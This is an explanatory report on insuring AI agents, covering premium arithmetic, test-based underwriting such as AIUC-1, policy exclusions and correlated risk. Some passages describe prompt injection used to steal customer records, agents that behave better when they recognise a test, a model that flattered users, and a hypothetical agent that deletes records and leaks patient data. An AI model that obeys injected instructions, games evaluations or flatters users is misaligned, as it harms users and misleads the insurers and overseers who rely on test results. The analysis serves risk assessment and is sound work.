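Longer tasks don't necessarily lead to more claims, because a better model may make fewer mistakes in the same job. But its owner may also give it bigger jobs, wider permissions and less supervision. Trout and colleagues cite research suggesting that agents' reliability is improving more slowly than their capabilities. Insurers can't tell from old claims which effect is stronger, because those claims come from agents that customers have since replaced.

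### The price of a $10 million policy

Take an invented deployer that wants $10 million of cover for an agent. The insurer guesses that such customers make 0.02 claims a year, or one every 50 years, and that the average claim costs $1.5 million. It wants to pay out 60% of its premiums in claims:

- Expected loss: 0.02 × $1.5 million = $30,000
- Premium: $30,000 ÷ 0.6 = $50,000

The premium is 0.5% of the policy limit, a figure insurers call the rate on line. With so little to go on, the guess about frequency could easily be wrong by a factor of ten:

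| True claims per year | Expected loss | Loss ratio at a $50,000 premium | Premium needed for a 60% loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | $3,000 | 6% | $5,000 |
| 0.02 | $30,000 | 60% | $50,000 |
| 0.2 | $300,000 | 600% | $500,000 |

Ordinary cyber insurance suggests what customers might pay. Chubb's cyber claims from companies with revenue of $1 billion or more came to about $440,000 per policy in 2025, so large companies already pay to insure risks bigger than the one in the bottom row. A small company expecting to pay $50,000 would probably go without cover if the price were $500,000.

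An insurer with 300 of these policies would soon notice if claims were ten times as frequent as it had assumed, because it would receive about 60 in the first year instead of six. It would take longer to notice if claims were twice as frequent, because a year with eight or nine claims would be unsurprising whether the true average was six or 12.

The cost of the largest claims is even harder to learn. Suppose one claim in ten uses up the full $10 million and the rest average about $560,000, which keeps the overall average at $1.5 million. The insurer with 300 policies would have a 55% chance of no $10 million claim in a given year. In such years its loss ratio would average about 20%, a third of the long-run figure, and it might be tempted to cut its prices.

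The insurer's losses also depend on who buys. Suppose half of its potential customers have a claim rate of 0.004 and the other half 0.036. The average is still 0.02, but a careful customer's expected loss is only $6,000, and many careful customers will refuse to pay $50,000. If all the careful customers leave, the remaining customers cost an average of $54,000 each, and the insurer loses money even before its expenses. Insurers call this adverse selection. The insurer could avoid it by telling the two groups apart before it sets the price, but without past claims it needs other evidence.

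### Test results instead of past claims

Trout and colleagues propose to get much of that evidence by testing each customer's agent. They set out the premium as a formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is how often one happens per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The system term adjusts the price for the agent's design, and the sector term adjusts it for the customer's industry. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for the chance that many customers claim at once.

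Suppose the invented deployer's agent processes 200,000 supplier invoices a year, and testers find that it does something it has no permission to do once in every 10,000 invoices. Leaving the last three multipliers at 1 and keeping 40% for costs and profit, the insurer could calculate the premium like this:

- Unauthorised actions per year: 200,000 ÷ 10,000 = 20
- Claims per year, if one such action in 1,000 leads to a claim: 20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.02
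- Expected loss: 0.02 × $1.5 million = $30,000
- Premium: $30,000 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = $50,000

The test provides the failure rate and the customer's records provide the number of invoices, but neither shows what share of unauthorised actions lead to a claim. If the true figure were one in 100, the premium should be $500,000. Testing therefore reduces the guesswork, but the insurer still needs loss data. Some of it could come from other fields, since a data breach probably costs about the same whether a person or an agent caused it.

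Testers estimate the probability of a loss by giving the agent realistic work and counting its failures. They estimate severity by attacking it, which the industry calls red teaming, and seeing how much damage they can make it do. If they spend two weeks trying to make the invoice agent send money to a fake supplier and never get more than $20,000 out of it, a $10 million loss looks less likely. Where several agents work together, testers can corrupt one agent's output and see whether the others catch the mistake.

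An agent's permissions also matter, and an underwriter can check them without testing the agent. Trout and colleagues recommend a "rule of two", under which an agent may have at most two of three abilities: reading material from untrusted sources, accessing private data, and either communicating with outsiders or making important changes inside the company. An agent with all three could read a malicious email, follow instructions hidden in it (an attack known as prompt injection), and send customer records to the attacker. Some defences against prompt injection rely on recognising suspicious text, which an attacker may disguise. Others, such as CaMeL, keep outside text separate from the agent's instructions. An insurer should give a larger discount for these because their protection doesn't depend on spotting the attack.

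Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. A 25% discount on the $50,000 annual premium would save the customer $12,500 a year. That may be enough to persuade a customer to restrict an agent's permissions, which costs little, but it probably wouldn't pay for regular adversarial testing.

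A change in usage can affect the price more than any discount. Companies often try an agent on a small scale and then expand its use suddenly. If the invoice agent went from 200,000 invoices a year to 2 million, its expected loss would rise from $30,000 to $300,000, even with the same error rate per invoice. A premium based on the customer's revenue would not reflect this increase.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to get usage figures from the companies that supply the models, much as some motor insurers get driving data from a device in the car. The suppliers can also see which version of a model a customer runs, which tools the agent uses, and how often their filters block its requests. An insurer could then ask for new tests whenever a customer changed models. But many customers would hesitate to let a supplier share such detailed records of their business, and the insurer would be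 relying on data from a company whose own model might have caused the loss.

### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up that employs Trout, has made the most developed attempt to connect tests to insurance. According to Fortune (2025), it launched in July 2025 with a plan to publish a standard for AI agents, have auditors check agents against it, and sell insurance priced by how safe each agent is. The standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements covering security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society.

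A company begins by choosing which of its agents to certify. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's safeguards and helps close them, then attacks the agent to see whether it leaks data, invents facts or uses its tools unsafely. An outside auditor reviews the evidence. The process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). The certificate lasts a year, but every quarter the agent has to pass further tests and AIUC revises the standard.

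These tests make AIUC-1 useful for pricing. Trout and colleagues compare it with three other frameworks, including ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. All three of the others require or recommend tests of reliability, but only AIUC-1 sets a score that an agent must reach. An underwriter can use an agent's test scores as well as the fact that it passed. Trout and colleagues imagine combining the scores with other information into a single rating. American property insurers use a similar rating for a town's fire service, which they score from 0 to 105.5, and charge less where the score is high.

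ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to buy a policy based on the standard. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* mentions more than 5,000 simulated attacks. By the same rule of thumb we used for policy-years, an agent that passed 5,000 independent tests could still fail once in about 1,700 attempts. For the invoice agent, that would mean up to 120 unauthorised actions a year instead of 20, and a premium of $300,000. The agent should fail less often at work, because attacks are harder to withstand than ordinary invoices. But many of the 5,000 are variations on the same attack, as Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* points out, so they provide less evidence than 5,000 independent tests would.

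In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser objects to how much of the process AIUC and its customers control. Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The customer also picks the auditor and decides what counts as an agent, because the standard doesn't define one. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, gave inflated ratings to companies paying them. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a claim.

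That reply is weaker than it sounds because, according to Mindgard, AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies for a commission, and a partner insurer pays the claims. On a flat commission of 15% (an invented figure), AIUC would earn $7,500 from the $50,000 policy whether or not the agent was safe. A share of the profits would give it a stronger reason to turn away bad risks, and Mindgard thinks AIUC's contract may include one. The partner insurer could also end the arrangement if it lost money, but only after the claims had arrived.

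Most of the people recommending this approach sell part of it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* discloses that three of its authors work for AIUC. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited to do the audits, and Mindgard sells software for testing agents. This doesn't make them wrong, and AIUC's own people have been frank about the main weakness. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, two of whom founded the company, wrote in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers still lacked sophisticated models of the risk from the most advanced AI.

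### Do good scores mean fewer losses?

There is not yet good evidence that agents with better test scores cause fewer insured losses. The argument that they will is based on evidence from other industries. Cyber insurers have found that outside scans of a company's systems help predict its claims. Carmakers redesigned their vehicles after American insurers began publishing crash-test ratings. The risk of death or serious injury in a rollover was 27% lower in 2010–2016 models than in 1995–1999 models, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of this fall to the ratings.

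Trout and colleagues argue that nuclear insurers priced their risk remarkably accurately by the 1970s, with very little data. This is the most encouraging precedent for insurers of rare AI incidents, but AI agents change much faster than nuclear reactors. They estimate that the cycle of building a technology, using it and learning from the results takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents. They see the short cycle as an advantage because mistakes come to light sooner, but for underwriters it also means that inspections go out of date sooner.

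AI capability benchmarks have been a poor guide to performance at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths projected from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is one commentator's comparison, and it covers capability rather than safety. But if safety scores were off by even a third as much, the error would exceed the factor of ten in the premium table.

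Tests can understate the risk if an agent recognises them and behaves better than it would in real use. Suppose the invoice agent does something unauthorised on one in 10,000 real invoices, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. The testers would record one failure in 100,000, and the insurer would charge $5,000 instead of $50,000. The Hugging Face breach showed that models can treat a test as something to beat. AIUC tests agents in the systems where customers use them, which should make tests harder to recognise, though thousands of attacks in quick succession don't look much like normal use.

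Insurers could check whether scores predict claims by comparing the two, but this would be slow. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers who average 0.02 claims a year each, and the half with worse scores has twice the expected claim rate of the other half. In the first year, the insurer would expect about 13 claims from the worse half and 7 from the better half, a gap that could easily be due to chance. After three years, it would expect totals of about 40 and 20, which would be fairly convincing. By then AIUC would have revised its standard about 12 times, so the result would apply to tests it no longer used.

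A quicker check would compare agents' scores with their near misses. The invoice agent takes 20 unauthorised actions a year, 1,000 times its rate of claims. If all 1,000 customers had similar agents and recorded these actions, the insurer would have about 20,000 records after one year and could see within weeks whether agents with good scores had fewer near misses. The insurer would still have to assume that agents with more near misses also cause more large losses, which seems reasonable for careless mistakes but less so for a rare and deliberate break-in.

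### What new laws will reveal

Companies have little reason to volunteer their near misses, but several governments have begun to require some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

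OpenAI took nearly a month to report the Medicare break-in after documenting it, much longer than these deadlines would allow. But a report to a state government helps an insurer only if the state publishes it or the developer hands over a copy. An underwriter can use the public safety frameworks to check what a developer has promised to do, but they don't show how often the safeguards fail. The audits could be more useful if insurers required access to the full report as a condition of cover.

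The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It also requires reports for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as some in medicine and recruitment. Most of this information will go only to regulators, according to Trout and colleagues. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

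The three American laws apply to developers, so they will provide almost no information about the invented deployer and its invoices. AI insurers could end up covering mainly the incidents that companies have to report, as early cyber insurers did with data breaches. Both CSIS and Trout et al. suggest a national database where companies could report AI failures without being named, modelled on the one American pilots use to report their mistakes. Insurers could start collecting data sooner by requiring their customers to log what their agents do, and to provide a technical account of the cause before the insurer settles a large claim.

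## What AI losses insurers cover and exclude

A policy pays only for the events its wording describes, so an insurer can owe nothing after a loss caused by an AI agent even if it priced the agent's risk correctly. Most cyber policies are written with a human intruder in mind, so a large claim over an agent may depend on a single definition.

### One loss under three policies

Take an invented software company that stores appointment records for a chain of clinics. It gives an AI agent a valid password and tells it to remove duplicate records. The agent also deletes thousands of genuine ones, and copies a file of patients' details to a public web page. No hacker is involved. The costs are:

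- Restoring the deleted records: $400,000
- Notifying patients and taking legal advice about the leak: $600,000
- The clinics' claim for the appointments they lost: $2 million

The company's cyber policy would probably pay for the leak, because these policies usually cover the cost of notifying people after an "unauthorised disclosure" of personal data, even an accidental one. Coverage for the deletion is less certain. Many policies pay to restore data only after "unauthorised access" or a "security failure", and this agent had permission to be in the system. Some policies also cover a "system failure", which can include accidents, so they might pay.

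Coverage can also depend on how a policy defines "user". CSIS describes a review of the summer's breaches, written with input from about 700 heads of information security, that advised companies to check this definition. If "user" means an employee or a contractor, the policy may not cover what an AI agent does.

A technology liability policy, which insurers call technology errors and omissions, pays when a customer claims that an "error or omission" in the company's services caused a loss. The clinics' claim fits that description well. The insurer could still refuse to pay if the policy covers only mistakes by employees, or if it regards removing duplicates as internal maintenance rather than a service to the clinics. The policy wouldn't normally cover the company's own costs.

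General liability insurance covers "bodily injury" and "property damage". The standard American form limits property damage to tangible property and says electronic data isn't tangible, so deleting data doesn't count as property damage. The form does cover the "publication" of material that violates someone's privacy. In 2016 a federal appeals court made the insurer Travelers defend Portal Healthcare Solutions, which had left patients' records where a web search could find them. But many general liability policies now exclude the disclosure of confidential data.

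| Policy | Restoring records ($400,000) | Notifying patients ($600,000) | The clinics' claim ($2 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Only if it covers system failures | Probably | Unlikely without a security failure |
| Technology liability | No | No | Probably, unless it excludes AI |
| General liability | No | No | No |

If these policies are read generously, the company recovers the whole $3 million, minus its deductibles, but if they are read strictly, it recovers $600,000. Technology companies often buy cyber and technology liability cover in one policy, which at least avoids a dispute between two insurers.

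The facts of a claim may be as hard to establish as the meaning of the policy wording. Li, an actuary, points out in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents leave a thin audit trail and don't always behave the same way twice. A company might therefore struggle to prove whether its agent misread an instruction or ignored it.

### How much coverage is silent

None of the three invented policies mentions AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in conventional policies of this kind, as Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) finds that professional indemnity, public liability and directors' policies don't mention AI either. The insurer may still pay under such a policy, but neither side knows whether it will until there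 is a claim, and perhaps a lawsuit.

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market in 2026. They listed 55 AI threats, from prompt injection to biased decisions, and 26 insurance items: 14 products that offer some form of AI cover, six older types of policy, and six sets of exclusions. That makes 1,430 pairings. Three people coded each one independently from product pages, regulatory filings and the trade press, using AI models to find sources. They applied these rules:

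- **Affirmative:** the insurer's public material names the threat, or uses a phrase broad enough to include it, such as "AI agent failure".
- **Silent:** the product neither clearly covers the threat nor excludes it, or the only evidence is a single press report.
- **Excluded:** the published wording rules the threat out.
- **No position:** the product has nothing to do with the threat, or there is too little public evidence.

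The coders found no position in 969 pairings. Of the other 461, they coded 52.7% as affirmative, 27.5% as silent and 19.7% as excluded. Leung and colleagues call the affirmative share an upper bound because cover for "hallucination" advertised on a product page counts as affirmative, whatever the contract says. The share would have been much smaller if they had required contract wording as evidence.

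The clinic example shows that the map can overstate coverage. The map rates standard cyber insurance as affirmative for leaks of sensitive information and for agents that misuse their tools, but a claim for the clinic's deleted records could easily fail. It lists no position for cyber insurance on rogue agents, and it rates technology liability as silent on all three threats.

The shares also give every pairing the same weight. Three products, from AIUC, Coalition and Armilla, account for 115 of the 243 affirmative pairings, while an exclusion that any American insurer using standard forms can adopt accounts for only three of the 91 exclusion pairings. The shares therefore don't show that insurers cover about half of AI risk.

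A table from the Geneva Association, which CSIS reproduces, shows much less coverage. It matches 14 kinds of AI risk with eight main types of corporate insurance. Of the 112 pairings, coverage is available for 13, limited for 9 and excluded for 90. The table leaves out most of the new AI insurance products, and many of its exclusions probably pair a risk with a policy that nobody would expect to cover it. It lists coverage for privacy and security breaches involving AI as available under cyber insurance.

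The threats insurers cover don't closely match the incidents that have been reported. In a companion study, Leung and colleagues compared their list of threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Seven products cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but the study found no incidents of it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products cover it. Insurers may cover drift despite the lack of documented incidents because they can measure it, or because companies rarely publicise it.

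### Exclusions

Insurers can end the silence by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms behind most American general liability policies. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sets out:

- **CG 40 47** excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and invasion of privacy.
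- **CG 40 48** excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** excludes bodily injury and property damage under cover for a company's products and completed work.

Each exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", including text, images and code. An agent built on a language model clearly qualifies. A camera system that passes or rejects parts on a production line may or may not qualify, depending on whether "reject" counts as a response.

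These forms get most of the publicity, but they matter little for the clinic example. General liability insurance would have paid little, if any, of the losses in that example even without them, and CG 40 47 removes only the slim chance that it would cover a claim over the leak. The forms would matter more if an agent switched off a factory's cooling system and started a fire.

The exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley is more serious for technology companies because it applies to errors and omissions policies and to policies that protect directors and trustees. It removes cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In the clinic example, the company would lose its best chance of recovering the $2 million. CSIS notes that the insurer could refuse a claim just because the person suing alleged that AI was involved. Leung and colleagues coded this exclusion as ruling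 out 39 of their 55 threats, compared with three for Verisk's forms, though they expect Verisk's forms to exclude more than that in practice.

In July 2026 Verisk's subsidiary confirmed that it was drafting more exclusions, specifically for AI agents. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. CSIS also cites a report in The Information on 23 April that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

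That figure is a share of requests, not of policies, and it would be more informative alongside the approval rate for other kinds of exclusions. Approval also doesn't require an insurer to use an exclusion. AIG obtained approval while stating that it had no current plans to use it, and a lawyer told Jergler that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until policies came up for renewal. On the other hand, insurers outside the "admitted" market, who now write most American cyber premiums, generally don't need a state's approval for their wording, so they could exclude AI without being counted in the figure.

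The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also narrow cover without an obvious exclusion, by revising definitions or adding questions to the application form. If a company answers that it uses no AI agents and a department later installs one, the insurer may argue that the company misrepresented its risk. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, thinks broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers make money by placing cover, so Doyle has a commercial interest in narrower exclusions, but so do policyholders.

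### New wording from cyber insurers

Cyber insurers have mostly tried to clarify their policies instead of excluding AI, according to Reuters. QBE treats AI as amplifying existing cyber risks, and will keep paying when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. The leak of patients' data would qualify, but a deletion by an agent with a valid password might not. Beazley told Reuters that companies want AI risks included in broad cyber policies and that it was developing new coverage. Its underwriters now ask structured questions about how customers govern their AI, and make the answers a condition of cover, according to CSIS.

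Ryan Kratz, head of cyber for North America at the insurer MSIG, emphasises AI that can find vulnerabilities and carry out attacks by itself. This is the easier problem for a policyholder, because an outside attack is still unauthorised access even if no human directs it.

These are mostly statements of intent, and whether a claim is paid will depend on the policy's wording. A clause that defined a security failure to include "an AI agent acting beyond the permission its owner gave it" would probably make the cyber policy cover the $400,000 for the deleted records. It wouldn't help if the agent had followed bad instructions exactly. A vice president at a Verisk underwriting business told Reuters that some insurers may treat an agent's costly decision as a non-cyber event if the agent was working as designed. The company would then have to rely on its technology liability policy.

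### Policies that name AI

Affirmative coverage, which expressly names AI losses, avoids some of these arguments. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. Other insurers sell separate policies or add AI clauses to existing ones:

| Product | What it covers | Limit | Would it pay for the clinic loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Failures by AI agents, including data leaks | Up to $50 million | Probably, if the agent is certified |
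| Armilla | Underperformance, false output and breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million | Probably |
| Munich Re's aiSure | Performance below an agreed level | Set for each guarantee | Perhaps not |
| AXA XL's generative AI clause | Poisoned data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Part of a cyber policy | Not if the company uses someone else's model |

Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. The policy has an unusually clear trigger, because it pays if the AI performs worse than an accuracy or error rate that the insurer and customer agreed on. This works well for a tool that screens thousands of mortgage applications but badly for rare disasters, since an agent that handled 9,999 jobs correctly and wrecked a database on the next would still be 99.99% accurate.

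AXA XL's clause applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, not to those that use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that an insurer can check a model's training data and testing only if its customer controls the model. Most companies that deploy AI use another company's model, so the clause doesn't apply to them.

The AIUC and Armilla limits are ample for a $3 million loss. But a $50 million limit is only 5% of the damage in the example contract, and a large company may face lawsuits for much more. Demand is also uncertain. In a Geneva Association survey, more than two-thirds of corporate insurance buyers said they would pay at least 10% extra for explicit cover of generative AI. For the hospital group whose cyber premium was $55,700, 10% would be about $5,600, far less than the $50,000 an insurer might need to cover one invoice agent.

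### What frontier developers hold

OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in October 2025, arranged through the broker Aon, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. If OpenAI were liable for the full $1 billion in the example contract, and the policy covered that kind of loss, OpenAI would have to pay the other $700 million. Kevin Kalinich, an Aon executive, said the industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies that supply AI models. A single large company can buy several billion dollars of cover for older risks such as property damage.

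Anthropic's largest known payment is the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a lawsuit over copyright, not a security breach. CSIS describes the money as coming from Anthropic's own balance sheet. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance didn't fully pay for the settlement, which leaves open whether it paid part. The IPO filing also disclosed rising costs for directors' insurance, as well as uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other people's losses without limit.

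Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. A captive can set money aside in advance and buy reinsurance for the largest losses. Without reinsurance, the developer still pays for its own losses.

Developers reduce their exposure more cheaply through their contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. If the software company in the clinic example paid $120,000 a year for its model and the model was entirely at fault, it could recover at most 4% of its $3 million loss. The cap applies only to customers, so Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, could in principle sue for all its losses, but it would have to prove in court that OpenAI was liable.

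In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, before a planned public sale of shares, Anthropic warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). An insurance executive considered the warning meaningful in Sellers' *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"* (2026). It is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't expect insurance to pay for a catastrophe, but weak evidence about how likely one is, because companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue.

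### Reading a refusal to insure

It is tempting to treat a refusal as a very high price, and to conclude that the insurer thinks a disaster is likely. Suppose three insurers each refuse to sell a $10 million policy. Each wants to pay out 60% of its premiums in claims, and for simplicity every claim uses the full limit:

| Reason for refusing | Chance of a claim each year | Premium needed | Obstacle |
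|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 30% | $5 million | No customer would pay half the limit |
| Unknown risk | Between 0.1% and 10% | $17,000 to $1.7 million | The insurer can't choose a price |
| Correlated risk | 1% | $167,000 | 1,000 customers could claim $10 billion at once |

The refusals look the same to an outsider, although the first insurer thinks a claim is 30 times as likely as the third does. Anthropic's phrase "capacity or expertise" covers the other two explanations, because an insurer needs capacity to bear the loss and expertise to estimate it.

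There is some evidence for all three. In its filing, AIG expected claims from generative AI to increase. In a Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 market participants, most answers about AI rested on opinion instead of data. Kalinich worries most about a mistake by one AI provider that causes losses for 1,000 or 10,000 customers. An insurer that could pay for a large loss at any one of them couldn't afford to cover them all.

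Insurers may also have a commercial motive for refusing to cover AI losses. They excluded cyber losses from their general policies, then sold cyber insurance separately. Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who advises insurers on AI exclusions, sees the "same playbook applied to AI", according to CSIS. An insurer following that playbook would exclude AI from its general policies even if it thought the risk was modest.

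The cover that insurers still offer is a better clue to why they refuse other risks. An insurer worried about unknown risk should be willing to cover customers whose systems it can inspect, as AIUC and AXA XL do. One worried about correlated risk should cover isolated failures and exclude those that hit many customers at once, and some insurers have discussed such exclusions. If the risk were just too high, testing and small limits would make little difference, and hardly anyone would offer $25 million or $50 million of cover to a business that uses AI. Unknown and correlated risks therefore explain the refusals better than high risk does for ordinary deployers. There is less evidence for frontier developers. Insurers sold OpenAI a policy, so they were willing to cover it at some price, but outsiders would need to know the premium to work out how likely those insurers thought a claim was.

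## Insuring losses that strike many companies at once

An insurer can afford to be wrong about any one customer as long as its customers' losses are unrelated. Suppose it sells 1,000 policies to businesses that use AI agents. Each has a $10 million limit and a 1% chance a year of a claim for the full amount, so the insurer pays 10 claims in an average year, or $100 million. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical year strays from the average) is:

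√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $10 million = about $31 million

Most years would cost between $70 million and $130 million, and even a 1-in-250 year would cost only about $190 million.

Now suppose that all 1,000 agents run on the same company's model, and that claims arise only if that model fails, which has a 1% chance of happening each year. The insurer's average cost is still $100 million a year, but it owes nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. This is called accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces claims from many policyholders at once.

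The insurer has to charge a higher premium when claims share a single cause than when they are independent. With independent claims, it could charge each customer $167,000, pay out 60% of that in claims, and survive the once-in-250-years loss with a reserve of less than $100 million. It needs a reserve of nearly $10 billion if the claims share a cause. If the investors who provide that reserve want 8% a year on top of the expected loss, their return adds $800 million to the annual cost. Each customer would then have to pay about $900,000, before the insurer's running costs, even though its chance of a claim is still 1%.

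Most real portfolios lie somewhere in between, and their claims records may not show where. Suppose each customer has a 0.9% annual chance of a claim from its own mistakes and a 0.1% chance from a failure of the shared model. The average loss is still $100 million a year. But the insurer has a 99% chance of going ten years without a shared failure, seeing about nine ordinary claims a year. That record would contain no sign of the possible $10 billion loss, so the insurer has to find the risk by asking what its customers depend on.

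### What AI customers depend on

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for over 80% of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. If the 1,000 customers matched the market and the three model providers had equal shares, about 270 customers would depend on each provider, and a failure at one could cost the insurer $2.7 billion.

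Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the only new obstacle to insuring AI. They argue that some of the other hard cases, such as deliberate wrongdoing, are old problems, and that the rest, such as agents whose design leaves them vulnerable to prompt injection, need better controls before anyone insures them.

Even without an outage, a provider can disrupt its customers' businesses by changing or withdrawing a model. In 2025 OpenAI made one of its models more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. A provider might also withdraw a model that thousands of businesses have tested and rely on. Trout and colleagues list several shared causes that don't involve a model provider. A flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, a widely used tool for building agents, could have leaked data from all of its customers'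 agents. A court ruling that made businesses liable for their agents' mistakes would increase claims across businesses. Agents from different companies might also trigger errors in one another, as trading programs have done in stock market crashes. Trout and colleagues doubt that more than fifty people in the world study this last problem full time.

Most companies that build applications on these models keep a second provider ready, which reduces the risk. If switching worked for nine customers in ten, an outage would produce 27 claims instead of 270. But switching can't recover leaked data, and the second provider may be down too, as in September's overlapping outages.

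For now, insurers control accumulation by excluding large failures at model providers and keeping most policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. The exclusions leave customers with the loss, and providers' standard terms usually let them recover no more than a year's fees. Trout and colleagues want insurers to measure the risk instead by recording which models, clouds and tools their customers use, something nobody currently does systematically.

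### The PHP flaws

In October 2026 insurers faced a weakness that thousands of their customers shared. On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. Researchers had found them with the help of AI. Wikipedia and some European government sites went offline. Sellers (2026) described the situation in *NSA warns of critical website flaw* as the one cyber insurers fear most.

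Attackers started trying to use the flaws four days before the fixes came out, and soon made millions of attempts. PHP is also built into products whose owners can't repair it and may not know it is there (Howard, 2026, *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers*). The rating agency AM Best said that insurers had long worried about an event like this and had therefore been reluctant to take on more cyber risk (Jones, 2026, *Insurance industry fears potential impacts from PHP2Shell*).

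Two weeks after the fixes, few claims had arrived. Tiago Henriques, chief underwriting officer at the insurer Coalition, gave several reasons (Hinton, 2026, *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm*). Crashing a vulnerable server is easy, but taking control of it requires weeks or months of work, because the server keeps changing where it stores things in memory. An attack built for one version of PHP also fails on others, and the vulnerable servers run dozens of versions. Even a successful break-in leads to a claim only when the attacker demands a ransom or steals data, often weeks later.

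Others expected attackers to move faster. The training company OffSec said that researchers had already bypassed the memory defence, and that one team had used AI to do in a week what once took top specialists months. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that by late October hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network connected to the American government. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been justified.

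The cost to the hypothetical insurer would depend on how quickly its customers installed the fixes. The median company rated by Moody's takes 87 days to repair half of the flaws that attackers are known to be using. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 customers use PHP, half of them are slow to patch, and attackers do serious damage to 4% of those. The insurer would face 14 claims, or $140 million. That is more than a normal year's claims from a single cause, but far less than $10 billion. The analytics firm CyberCube likewise expects a long series of losses instead of one catastrophe.

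Losses from a flaw in a hosted AI model would probably come in hours or days instead of months. All the customers using a given version run the same model on the provider's computers, so an attack that works on one may work on all of them, without the adjustments that slowed the PHP attackers. But the provider can also repair the model for everyone at once, whereas millions of website owners have to install the PHP fixes themselves. The total losses would therefore depend heavily on how fast the provider noticed the problem.

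Insurers can also limit what they owe for slow repairs. Chubb has a clause that gives customers 45 days to patch a published flaw, after which they bear a growing share of the loss. Many would miss that deadline if they patched at the speed of the median company in Moody's data. Customers of an AI provider can't patch its model, so a similar clause would do little to reduce the risk.

### Where private cover runs out

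Reinsurers can take some of this risk from insurers, but they insure many insurers at once, so exposures to the same provider build up again on their books. Swiss Re, one of the largest reinsurers, maintains that "extreme cyber accumulation" is by definition beyond what private companies can bear (Hinton, 2026). Because this is a definition, it doesn't show how large a loss they can bear.

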